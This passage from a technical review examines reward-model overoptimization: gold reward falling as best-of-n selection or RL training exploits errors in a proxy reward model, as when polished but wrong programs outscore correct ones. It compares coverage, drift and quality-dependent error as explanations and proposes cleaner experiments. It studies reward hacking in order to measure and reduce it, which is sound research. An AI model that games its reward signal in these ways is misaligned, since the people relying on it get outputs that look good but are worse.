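The first premise is true by construction. The second is probably true of the main tests, but Gao and colleagues leave out two details. They write that the comparisons used responses "from the policy" but don't say which of the two policy sizes they mean. If the 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated all of them, the tests with the larger policy used a reward model trained on another model's outputs.

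They also do not say how many pairs they sampled per prompt. Sampling one pair for each of 100,000 prompts would cover many prompts but train the reward model on only two responses to each. Sampling a hundred pairs for each of 1,000 prompts would cover the best and worst responses to each prompt much better, but for far fewer prompts. Both designs satisfy the second premise, yet they could leave the reward model with quite different weaknesses.

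The third premise holds for averages over many prompts, but not for every prompt. The paper gives one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner was a description of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer, "A sponge". A decline in gold reward in these experiments therefore means that responses got worse by the gold model's standard, which can differ from a person's.

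Whether the best-of-n results show overoptimization without a distribution shift depends on what "shift" means. The gold reward declined with no change in the weights and no drift, which implies that the initial policy's calibration curve turns down somewhere. But the output distribution did shift, by up to 10 nats.

A coverage gap is harder to rule out, especially at large n. At n = 1,000, a typical winner outranks all but one in 1,400 of the initial policy's responses. If the 180,000 training responses rank like fresh samples from that policy, about 125 of them would rank that high, but only about two would rank as high as a typical winner at n = 60,000. A decline that begins at a small n is therefore better evidence against the coverage explanation than one that appears only near the largest n.

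### Replications and their training data

Three later papers repeated parts of this experiment with open models: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues), *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). They differ in where the reward model's training responses came from.

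| Experiment | Source of the training responses | Training comparisons | Is the second premise true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The policy, size not stated | 90,000 | Probably |
| Coste and colleagues | The initial policy, two responses per prompt | 46,000 | Yes |
| Jinnai and colleagues | A ready-made preference dataset | 1,000 to 4,000 | Not shown |
| Aouad and colleagues | The initial policy, 600 responses per prompt | Up to 300,000 | Yes |

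Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold reward model with 7 billion, and n up to 12,500. They trained one set of proxies on correct labels and another on the same responses with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human evaluators. With the partly reversed labels, gold reward followed the trend Gao and colleagues had found. With correct labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe at the values of n they had the compute to test. Sampling and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

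The correct-label runs still contain some evidence of a decline. The five proxies with 44 million parameters differed only in their random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. Some of them overoptimized, but the one with the highest validation loss did not, so validation loss, the usual test of a reward model, did not predict which ones would.

The policy, the training responses and the range of n were the same for both sets of labels, so neither the output shift nor the supply of training responses changed. Yet the decline was much easier to see when some labels were randomly reversed. Random reversals don't favour any particular kind of response, so with unlimited data a flexible reward model would still learn roughly the right order. With 46,000 comparisons, some accidental patterns remain. The reward model learns them, and best-of-n selects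 the responses whose scores they raise most.

Earlier work suggests the same. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a simulator that replaces human evaluators with language models and adds label noise to their choices. According to Jinnai and colleagues, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 in the paper's experiments with 25% label noise.

In their own test, Jinnai and colleagues trained proxies with 1 billion parameters on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 entries of AlpacaFarm's preference data. Gold reward rose at first, then fell beyond n = 32. This confirms that best-of-n can cause a decline without training the policy. But they do not identify the policy that wrote the candidates, and the preference data was ready-made, so the test cannot show that the proxies were trained on that policy's responses.

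They also used their gold reward model differently. They trained it on all 9,600 entries of the same dataset and did not use it to label the proxies' training data. Proxy and gold reward could therefore disagree because each model had fitted the original labels differently. The proxies also correlated weakly with gold reward, with an average rank correlation between 0.19 and 0.36.

Aouad and colleagues describe their training data most fully. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from one fixed policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the comparisons. For the best-of-n tests, they used 128 new prompts and n up to 8,192.

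The highest gold reward Aouad and colleagues reached grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99% of the variation between training runs. The pattern also held for larger proxies and noisy labels. But they analyse the height of the peak and not the size of any drop after it, so their scaling law is not evidence about how badly selection can go wrong past the peak.

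### Were the winners outside the training distribution?

Gao and colleagues explain their law with two of the Goodhart effects. They attribute the part of the shortfall reflected in α to regressional Goodhart. They expect β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, where the selected samples fall outside the reward model's training distribution.

This interpretation of α fits the model with independent normal noise. In the earlier example, where gold reward and noise had equal variances, the winner's gold reward was between 0.92 and 0.95 times d at every n from 10 to 10,000. Regressional Goodhart therefore makes gold reward almost linear in d, as the term αd describes.

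The evidence that β reflects extremal Goodhart is weaker. Gao and colleagues argue for this partly by ruling out independent normal noise, which never makes gold reward decline. But heavy-tailed noise and errors that depend on quality remain possible explanations alongside extremal Goodhart. They also interpret the fall in β with proxy size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust, but larger models could equally be making fewer mistakes on familiar responses. Their example of overlong answers came from policies optimized in other experiments, and they did not measure how unusual the best-of-n winners were.

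β may also contain something other than Goodhart effects. When Gao and colleagues fitted the same formula to the proxy rewards, they found a much smaller β, but the curve still bent slightly. Best-of-n always selects the highest proxy reward, so bad selection cannot explain that bend. It reflects the shape of the score distribution, which could bend the gold curve too.

Gao posted about the paper on a web forum under the username leogao, and a reader there doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly into the terms of a formula. The person who replied defended the separation for one kind of regressional Goodhart but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry". Another reply lists three gaps between a reward model and what people want: the model is less valid outside its training distribution, it does not capture its training data perfectly, and the data do not perfectly reflect human intent.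 In the best-of-n experiments, the second gap could cause the gold reward score to decline even if every winning response were similar to those in the training data.

Two comparisons show that sparse training data cannot be the whole explanation for overoptimization. All the proxies in Gao and colleagues' size experiment were trained on the same amount of data, yet β varied with their size. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, changing only the random seed affected whether a proxy overoptimized. Neither comparison rules out a coverage gap, because a larger reward model, or one trained with a better seed, may extrapolate better to responses outside its training data, and best-of-n selects different responses under each proxy.

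Coste and colleagues also tested a remedy that changes neither the policy nor the data. They scored each response with all five proxies and used the lowest score, so a response needed a high score from every proxy to be selected. Under best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization with either set of labels. Averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimization when the labels were noisy. At least part of the decline must therefore have come from errors that the five proxies did not share.

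The theory in Aouad and colleagues' paper helps to separate missing data from a decline. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. They prove that no selection method can then raise average gold reward by more than

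σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

however large the KL divergence. If every response suits the prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%.

The limit describes a plateau in gold reward, not a decline. In the proof that such gains are achievable, each response's proxy reward is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A response about which the comparisons provide no information gets an average score, so more optimization does not favour it. Missing data alone therefore stop gold reward from rising further. Gold reward declines only if the reward model also scores some poor responses too highly, as a neural network easily can.

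### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues explain Gao and colleagues' results differently. They found light-tailed scores in open reward models and attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality, meaning that the features that earn undeserved proxy reward may also make responses worse.

Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones did not, and that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models too. They did not test the proxies from the original experiment, so their measurements do not show which of these explanations is correct.

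The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment are noiseless, and the prompt and response completely determine both the gold reward and the proxy reward. The error, the difference between the two rewards, is therefore a fixed function of the text. It is noise only in the sense that it varies over the policy's responses. Nothing in the training procedure makes that variation independent of quality, so the error plausibly depends on quality.

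Gold reward falls as n grows only if the proxy's errors depend on quality in a way that makes the highest-scoring responses worse, on average, than others that score lower. A calibrated proxy's errors also depend on quality, because it underrates the best responses at each score and overrates the worst, but it never makes gold reward fall as n grows.

Even with perfect labels and unlimited data, training on comparisons can produce a reward model that favors responses with a lower average gold reward. Suppose the reward model can detect only whether a response sounds confident. Hedged responses all have a gold reward of 0. Of the confident responses, 80% are right and have a gold reward of 1, while 20% are dangerously wrong and have a gold reward of −9, so the average is −1. But confident responses win 80% of their comparisons with hedged ones. Because a comparison does not record the size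 of a win or loss, the Bradley–Terry model scores confident responses 1.39 points higher.

If 10% of the initial policy's responses are confident, average gold reward falls from −0.10 at n = 1 to −0.81 at n = 16. A tenth of the training responses are also confident, so the training data covers them, and the labels contain no errors. Unlike the decline Gao and colleagues measured, this one begins immediately, but it shows that error-free labels and responses covered by the training data do not guarantee that best-of-n selects a good response.

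Extremal Goodhart and dependent error can overlap. If a reward model overrates overlong responses because it has seen too few of them, its errors are larger on worse responses, which is a form of dependence. The explanations differ on whether more data would correct the errors. If the selected responses were just too rare in the training set, more comparisons between the policy's ordinary responses should eventually correct their scores. In the example with confident responses, more comparisons would never do so. Gao and colleagues found that more data reduced overoptimization, which somewhat favours rarity as the explanation, but more data also reduces ordinary fitting errors on familiar responses.

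## Tests on fixed pools of answers with current reward models

In the experiments so far, the gold reward was usually another reward model's score. Other researchers use correctness instead and run best-of-n on a fixed pool of answers, which they generate and check once.

With a fixed pool, every value of n draws on the same responses, so only selection can change the accuracy. Researchers can also swap the reward model, or change the text it receives, without changing the responses or their average accuracy, so any difference in the results comes from the scores.

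*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports an early case on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A verifier with 6 billion parameters scored each solution by estimating whether it was correct. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. The paper suggests that a long search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. With 3,200 solutions, letting about 30 of the highest-scoring ones vote on the final answer worked better than using the top one.

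Accuracy can also level off without falling. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes pools of 10,000 responses from two Llama 3 models, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. When a reward model selected the response, accuracy stopped improving at around 100 samples. The share of problems with at least one correct response kept growing and eventually passed 95%, so the reward model failed to select correct responses that were in the pool.

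### Failures in code

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on PPE, a public collection of graded responses from 2024. It has 32 responses per prompt, written by four policies: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks are competition math, graduate-level science, general exam questions, short Python programs and following exact instructions. Pairing each task with each reward model gives 65 combinations.

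For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with that of all 32. The top four were less accurate in only six pairs, all on the Python task.

| Reward model | Response pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of top four minus all 32 (points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
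| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The Eurus pair is the only one of the 65 with a statistically supported rise and fall. Its loss of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0) amounts to about 30 fewer correct programs on the task's 507 problems. Four other reward models made results worse from the first extra sample, so picking a response at random would have been better than using them to select from any number of samples. The intervals for their losses are 12.8 to 20.2 points for Starling, 13.2 to 21.3 for InternLM2-7B, 3.0 to 11.9 for Nemotron and 0.2 to 8.8 for InternLM2-1.8B. The InternLM2-1.8B loss is not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

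In four of the six cases, the reward model ranked pairs less accurately than chance, and in the other two it did only slightly better than chance. The models were therefore poor overall, not just at the highest scores, and ordinary rank accuracy would have revealed the problem almost as well as a special measure of the top scores.

Gui and colleagues checked this by splitting the prompts for each pair in half, using one half to choose a limit on n and the other to see whether the limit helped, then swapping the halves. The limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 cases. When one of these nine was compared with one of the other cases, the accuracy of the top four identified the riskier case 98.3% of the time (95% interval 95.4% to 99.8%), and rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time (92.7% to 99.5%). Nine cases are too few to tell which measure is better. Some reward models in their simulations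 combined high rank accuracy with low accuracy among the top answers, but none in this test did.

The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked like ordinary code. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include a description of it. They were less likely to contain examples or assertions that test the code. Gui and colleagues describe these errors as polished, and caution that the comparison does not show which features caused the high scores.

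The winners were not especially rare either. At n = 32, about one in 47 of the policy's responses ranks as high as a typical winner, so a training set of a few thousand programs from the same policy would have included many that ranked this high. Rarity within the policy's own output therefore explains these failures poorly, but the policy's output as a whole may have differed from the reward model's training data.

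The results depend on the policy. Eurus's top four programs were 13.0 points more accurate than the average response when Llama 3 wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. On Haiku's programs, accuracy fell by 17.8 points from its peak to n = 32. The other five reward models also helped with some policies and hurt with others. The reward models may have been trained on code more like Llama's, or Haiku's mistakes may be harder to spot.

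### The same answers in another format

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues changed only the text that the reward model received. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 256 responses to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and to each of 1,319 GSM8K questions. Four reward models scored these responses, first with the question and then without it.

None of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported decline by n = 256 when the input included the question, and only Tulu 3 8B on MATH-500 showed one when the question was left out. Tests with two other versions of the input helped narrow down the cause.

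| Text given to Tulu | Response pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Loss by n = 256 (points), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| The words "Question omitted" and the answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Another problem's question and the answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The missing question alone does not explain the decline, because Tulu was not given the question in the third version either. The difference lies in the chat template, the markup that identifies which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The answer-only version presented the answer as the user's message, so Gui and colleagues warn that it changed both the available information and the speaker's role.

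This makes the experiment unusual evidence about coverage. The policy and all 128,000 responses were the same in every row, so there was no drift. But the clearest decline on MATH-500 came when the answer was put in the user's place. Tulu had probably seldom scored such input, because a reward model normally learns to score an assistant's reply to a user.

The failure was also broad, since Gui and colleagues estimate from the best value of n that the calibration curve turned down near the 75th percentile, with about a quarter of the responses beyond the turn. Part of the loss may reflect formatting, because the grader checked for a final answer in a box, and the top 1% of responses in the answer-only version were 2.6 percentage points less likely to have one.

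### Larger pools on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues used much larger pools, with about 20,000 responses per prompt from each policy. For each n, they drew 50 random subsets of the pool and averaged the accuracy of the winning responses. They used four ready-made reward models. The smallest was OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project.

When OASST scored the GSM8K responses, accuracy rose and then fell. The table shows by what percentage accuracy at n = 8,192 differed from the policy's accuracy without selection.

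| Policy | OASST (1.4B), with standard error | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% ± 1.2 | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% ± 1.9 | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% ± 2.0 | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

Only OASST made the policies less accurate than random choice. On MATH, it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 20% (standard error 8), but most of its other results on MATH and on college-level exam questions were within the margin of error. A gain over random choice does not rule out a decline, because accuracy could have been higher at some smaller n.

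Pessimistic selection, which limits how strongly a high score can favour a response, turned all four OASST losses on GSM8K into gains of 0.3% to 5.2%. Huang and colleagues had tuned how strict this limit was, but they ran best-of-n at a fixed n of 8,192. A smaller n would also have avoided much of the loss.

They suggest that best-of-n kept improving in some cases because the responses were more "in-distribution" for the reward model. As evidence, they compare the scores of correct and incorrect responses to one GSM8K question. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring incorrect response scored lower than the highest-scoring correct one, so a large enough n would always return a correct response to that question. This shows that ArmoRM ranked the top responses well, but not that they resembled its training data, since a reward model can also be right about unfamiliar text.

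### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A more direct attempt to measure familiarity comes from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Their method, called caution, lowers a response's score if it looks unusual to a second network:

1. Sample responses from the policy to a set of training questions.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the activity of one internal layer.
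3. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce that activity from the same text.
4. For each new candidate, measure the predictor's squared error and subtract a multiple of it from the proxy reward.

The predictor should be accurate only on text like its training examples, so a large error suggests that the text is novel. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such errors as a bonus to encourage exploration, but Yu and colleagues use them as a penalty.

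They tested a Llama 3.2 policy with 3 billion parameters and n up to 512, with OASST as the main reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K training questions. BigBench-Hard, the third test set, contains difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table gives the peak accuracy over all n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
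|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Proxy reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improved steadily with n, but in their figures it fell 1.5 points from its peak.

Yu and colleagues explain reward hacking as the selection of responses outside the reward model's training distribution. If they are right, this happened even though the policy never changed, and a penalty on unfamiliar responses should help, as it did. But the predictor used to compute the penalty was trained on the policy's own responses, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. A large penalty therefore shows that a response is unusual for the policy, Llama 3.2, not that the reward model,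 OASST, was trained on few responses like it. OASST dates from 2023 and Llama 3.2 from 2024, so none of the policy's responses were in OASST's training data.

Choosing the most familiar response, using the penalty alone without the reward model, beat the peaks in the table's first row on all three test sets, by 5.6 points on BigBench-Hard. Those peaks were at least as accurate as random choice, because the tests included n = 1. If unfamiliarity only marked the responses whose scores were unreliable, choosing the most familiar response would be no better than choosing at random. Typical responses were evidently more likely to be correct, which makes the penalty a second measure of quality. Adding it to the score would therefore help even if the reward model's errors had nothing to do with coverage.

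One published example suggests that the penalty can detect missing formatting. The prompt asked for a final line with four hash signs and a number. Of 1,000 responses, the one with the highest proxy reward explained its reasoning at length, reached a wrong answer and left out that line. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. Yu and colleagues attribute the large penalty to the absence of the requested format, which the policy's responses commonly include. A simple check for the final line might also have caught this response.

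Two comparisons also make it harder to interpret the penalty as a measure of novelty. The best accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K was 81.0% when the predictor had to reproduce the reward model's internal activity, and 74.9% when it had to reproduce the output of a random network. The penalty therefore helped by using information that the reward model had already extracted, and unusual text in general was not the main problem. Predictors that reproduced the internal activity more accurately were also no better at selecting answers. The largest ones had about half the error of the small ones but gave lower accuracy.

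The paper's theory assumes the coverage explanation and does not test it. Its model assumes that proxy and gold reward are jointly normal, agree on familiar features, and can differ only on unfamiliar ones. Under those assumptions, best-of-n selects worse responses than caution does, but gold reward never rises and then falls.

A better test would train the predictor on the responses used to train the reward model. If accuracy fell with distance from those responses among winners with the same proxy reward, that would be evidence of a coverage gap.

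### What the reward models had learned from

Whether these tests rule out a coverage gap as well as drift depends on where each reward model's training responses came from.

| Study | Reward models | Trained on the tested policy's samples? | Decline as n grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* | Made for the study | Yes | Yes, beyond n = 400 |
| *Large Language Monkeys* | Ready-made | Not by design | No, a plateau |
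| Gui and colleagues | Ready-made | Not by design | Yes, in code and for Tulu with answers alone |
| Huang and colleagues | Ready-made | Not by design | Yes, with OASST on GSM8K |
| Yu and colleagues | Ready-made | No for OASST | Yes |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Made for the study | Yes | Yes, in some runs |

Some of the off-the-shelf reward models may have been trained on responses similar to the tested ones, but the design doesn't ensure this. Their declines therefore show only that overoptimization doesn't require a shift in the policy's distribution.

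The verifier in the 2021 study had learned from the policy's own solutions to other problems, labelled as right or wrong. Its decline is better evidence, but a typical winner at n = 400 already ranks in the top 1 in 578 of the policy's solutions, so the training data may have contained few examples ranked that high.

### A cleaner test

An experiment that excludes a coverage gap has to make sure that the reward model learned from responses like the winners themselves. It could run as follows:

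1. Keep one policy fixed and sample several thousand responses to each of many prompts. Divide each prompt's responses at random into a training pool and a test pool.
2. Label responses from the training pool with the gold reward and train a reward model on them.
3. Run best-of-n on the rest of the training pool, label the winners, add them to the training data and train again. Repeat this until the data contain many winners for every n under study, since each new reward model picks different ones.
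4. Measure gold reward on the test pool for each n, with several random seeds.
5. Train a second reward model on the same number of labelled responses from a different policy, and test it on the same pool.

If gold reward still declined in the fourth step, lack of coverage could not be the reason. The reward model would be wrongly scoring kinds of response that were common in its training data, perhaps because it was too small to represent the gold reward. If gold reward declined only with the reward model from the fifth step, lack of coverage would be the likely cause.

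Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment that partly meets the first two conditions. They used the pool that Coste and colleagues had built for their ensemble tests, which has 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They drew pairs from this pool, labelled them using a larger reward model as the gold reward, and trained proxies with 44 million parameters. The training sets had 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either correct labels or 25% of the labels reversed, and they trained each version with four random seeds. They then scored the responses to 800 prompts, but did not specify whether those prompts had also supplied training pairs.

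Gold reward rose and then fell in some runs even with correct labels, and the pattern was clearer with reversed labels and with less training data. A coverage gap could explain the effect of less data. At n = 1,000, about 14 of the 20,000 responses in the smallest training set would rank as high as a typical winner, compared with about 110 in the largest set. But less data also makes a reward model worse on common responses, so the comparison does not show whether the coverage gap is the cause.

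Coverage is a harder explanation to support for other runs. In some, gold reward fell as soon as n rose from 1 to 2. At n = 2, a typical winner outranks only 71% of the policy's responses, and thousands of the training responses ranked at least that high. These proxies must have scored ordinary responses wrongly, even though the same policy supplied their training data. The proxies' small size and, in half the runs, the reversed labels are more plausible causes than a lack of similar examples. In a few other runs, gold reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose sharply. A gap in coverage at the very top of the scores would not produce that pattern either.

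The experiment lacks the third and fifth steps. Khalaf and colleagues did not add winners to the training data, so the falls that began only at large n could still come from having few training examples near the top. They also did not train a matching reward model on another policy's responses, which would show how much coverage contributes.

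## What changes when the policy itself is trained

Gold reward can fall on a fixed pool of responses without any training. Training may still add other failures. Responses that the initial policy would almost never write can become common, and training can change which responses occur at a given proxy reward. According to the drift view, these changes are the main cause of overoptimization.

### The case for drift

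An early proposal for reward models, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), allowed for a changing policy by training the reward model and the agent at the same time, with the user giving feedback throughout. An agent could need weeks of play to learn an Atari game, so the user could not judge every move, and the reward model would have to score the rest. An agent that has practised for weeks also reaches parts of the game that a beginner never sees, where a reward model trained only on a beginner's play would have to extrapolate.

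Language models can change just as much, because updates accumulate. Suppose each update raises the odds of an unusual style of response by 50%. A style that starts out in one of every million responses would then appear in more than half of them after 35 updates. Best-of-1,000 sampling could raise it to at most one in 1,000.

Training also has no firm limit on how far it can move the policy from its initial distribution. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by direct search has a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama 2. A policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from Llama 2, compared with only 10 nats for best-of-60,000 sampling. A reward model's training data probably contains nothing like this text.

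That example shows what is possible, but training may lead to something very different. The sequence scores only 1.9 points above Llama 2's average. With a KL penalty, a policy that always wrote it would do better than the initial policy only if β, the weight on the penalty, were below about 0.0014. Reinforcement learning also learns only from responses that the policy samples, so it could reach such a sequence only through a series of more likely ones that also score well.

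*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a more precise argument that the usual procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training. Given enough comparisons between the initial policy's responses, a reward model ends up with the parameters that best predict preferences among those responses. Training then changes the policy's responses, and different parameters would usually be better for the new ones. More comparisons between the initial policy's responses only bring the reward model closer to the parameters that suit those responses.

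The argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches people's preferences everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues make this assumption, which is reasonable. If some setting did match, it would be best for both policies, and training on unlimited data from the initial policy would find it, since a language model gives every response some probability. But although drift can expose a misspecified model's errors, selection can also expose them when the policy never changes, as happened with the straight line in the example from Bastani and colleagues.

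### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and change how much each one counts. If p is the initial policy and q the current one, a comparison between responses A and B gets the importance weight

w = q(A|x) q(B|x) / (p(A|x) p(B|x)).

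Pairs count more if the current policy would often generate them and less if it has stopped generating them. With enough data, training on the weighted comparisons gives the same reward model as training on new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

The procedure runs in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the new weights.
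4. Continue training the policy, now with a KL penalty for moving away from its latest version instead of the initial one.

In the main tests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward and labelled 278,496 pairs of responses. The win rate was how often this gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, standard reinforcement learning with PPO had a win rate of 62.9%, and two retrainings raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. In single runs, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 47.3% to 75.4%, while two models on a chatbot task gained only about three points each. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

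These gains over PPO are large, but the retrained reward model is only one of the changes. The next table separates the changes, using one run of each version on summarization.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimizer and value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

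Of the 12.1 points gained, 7.9 came from changing the starting point of the KL penalty, with the original reward model still in place. This change lets the policy move further from the initial one, yet gold reward rose. It should have fallen if distance from the initial policy were what made the reward model fail. Retraining the reward model added the other 4.2 points, which is not far above the variation between seeds in the main tests (a standard deviation of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method).

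The weights in these runs were also very different from the ones in the theory. If the current policy were best-of-64, the exact importance weight of a single pair could reach 4,096, and keeping the theoretical limit on the reward model's error unchanged could take about 17 million times as many comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. With these changes, a pair that is 10^43 times less likely under the current policy than under the initial one counts only about 10% less than a pair that is equally likely under both, and no pair counts more than 0.3% extra.

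A separate set of single runs used powers of up to 0.03 without the cap, which reweight the data much more strongly. Win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Following the policy's distribution more closely did not visibly improve the result.

### Would a perfect correction single out drift?

Even if exact weights had removed a decline completely, drift might not have caused the decline. A trained policy's responses score higher than the initial policy's, so the weights emphasise comparisons between high-scoring responses. A reward model's errors on those same responses do the most harm under best-of-n.

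An invented example shows the overlap. Suppose a response's quality depends only on its length, and the initial policy's responses are ranked from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. Gold reward rises linearly from 0 at rank 0 to 1 at rank 0.9, then falls linearly to 0 at rank 1. The reward model can represent only a straight line in the rank. Fitted by least squares to all responses, the line has a slope of 0.8, so best-of-64 selects the longest candidate, and the selected responses have an average gold reward of 0.15.

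Refitting the line with the importance weights of best-of-64 puts nearly all the weight on ranks above 0.9, and the slope becomes −9.9. The new reward model gives the shorter of two winners a higher score, and choosing that one raises average gold reward to 0.23. Retraining repaired the score at these high ranks, even though best-of-64 reweights responses using only their scores and caused no drift.

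The method's limits suggest that new kinds of response are not the explanation. Importance weights add no information about responses missing from the original comparisons. A sequence at −1,340 nats will not be among 278,496 pairs from the initial policy, so no weighting of those pairs can correct its score directly. Any benefit from reweighting must therefore come from information in the initial policy's own responses.

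A fall in the reward model's accuracy is ambiguous for a similar reason. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Ackermann and colleagues show that the reward model ranks the current policy's outputs less and less accurately as training proceeds, and that retraining with exact weights brings the policy close to the optimum. But accuracy would probably also fall under best-of-n selection, because the winning outputs all have high, similar scores, and pairs with nearly equal scores are the hardest to rank.

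A control experiment could separate the two explanations. One reward model would use importance weights from the trained policy. Another would use weights that depend only on the prompt and the proxy reward but favour high scores just as strongly. If the first model led to a clearly better policy, that would be evidence that drift matters.

### Giving the reward model the policy's internal states

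*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another attempt to keep the reward model up to date. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy's last layer computes while processing a response. An added layer combines these with the reward model's representation of the text, and the hidden states gain influence as training continues.

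After each policy update, R2M also trains the added layer and the final scoring layer, using no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. A second training term widens the score differences within each group of responses.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. On summarization with Pythia, it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval result to 26.4%, so the hidden states carry useful information. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.8% on AlpacaEval but reduced the summarization result to 66.9%, so updating a reward model during training is not enough by itself.

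Huang, Xia and colleagues attribute the gains partly to keeping up with the policy's distribution shift. But the reward model also improved on a fixed test set from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, where its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy and to 77.4% with a Qwen policy. The responses in that test set do not change with the policy, so this result suggests that R2M made the reward model better at judging responses in general, which would also help best-of-n. The R2M policies moved further from the initial policy than those trained with a fixed reward model and still performed better.

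### Gold reward at equal proxy reward

A more precise test keeps the reward model fixed and compares the trained policy's responses with the initial policy's responses to the same prompt with the same score. The average gold reward of these responses can differ only because of drift, so the drift was harmful if the trained policy's average is lower and beneficial if it is higher.

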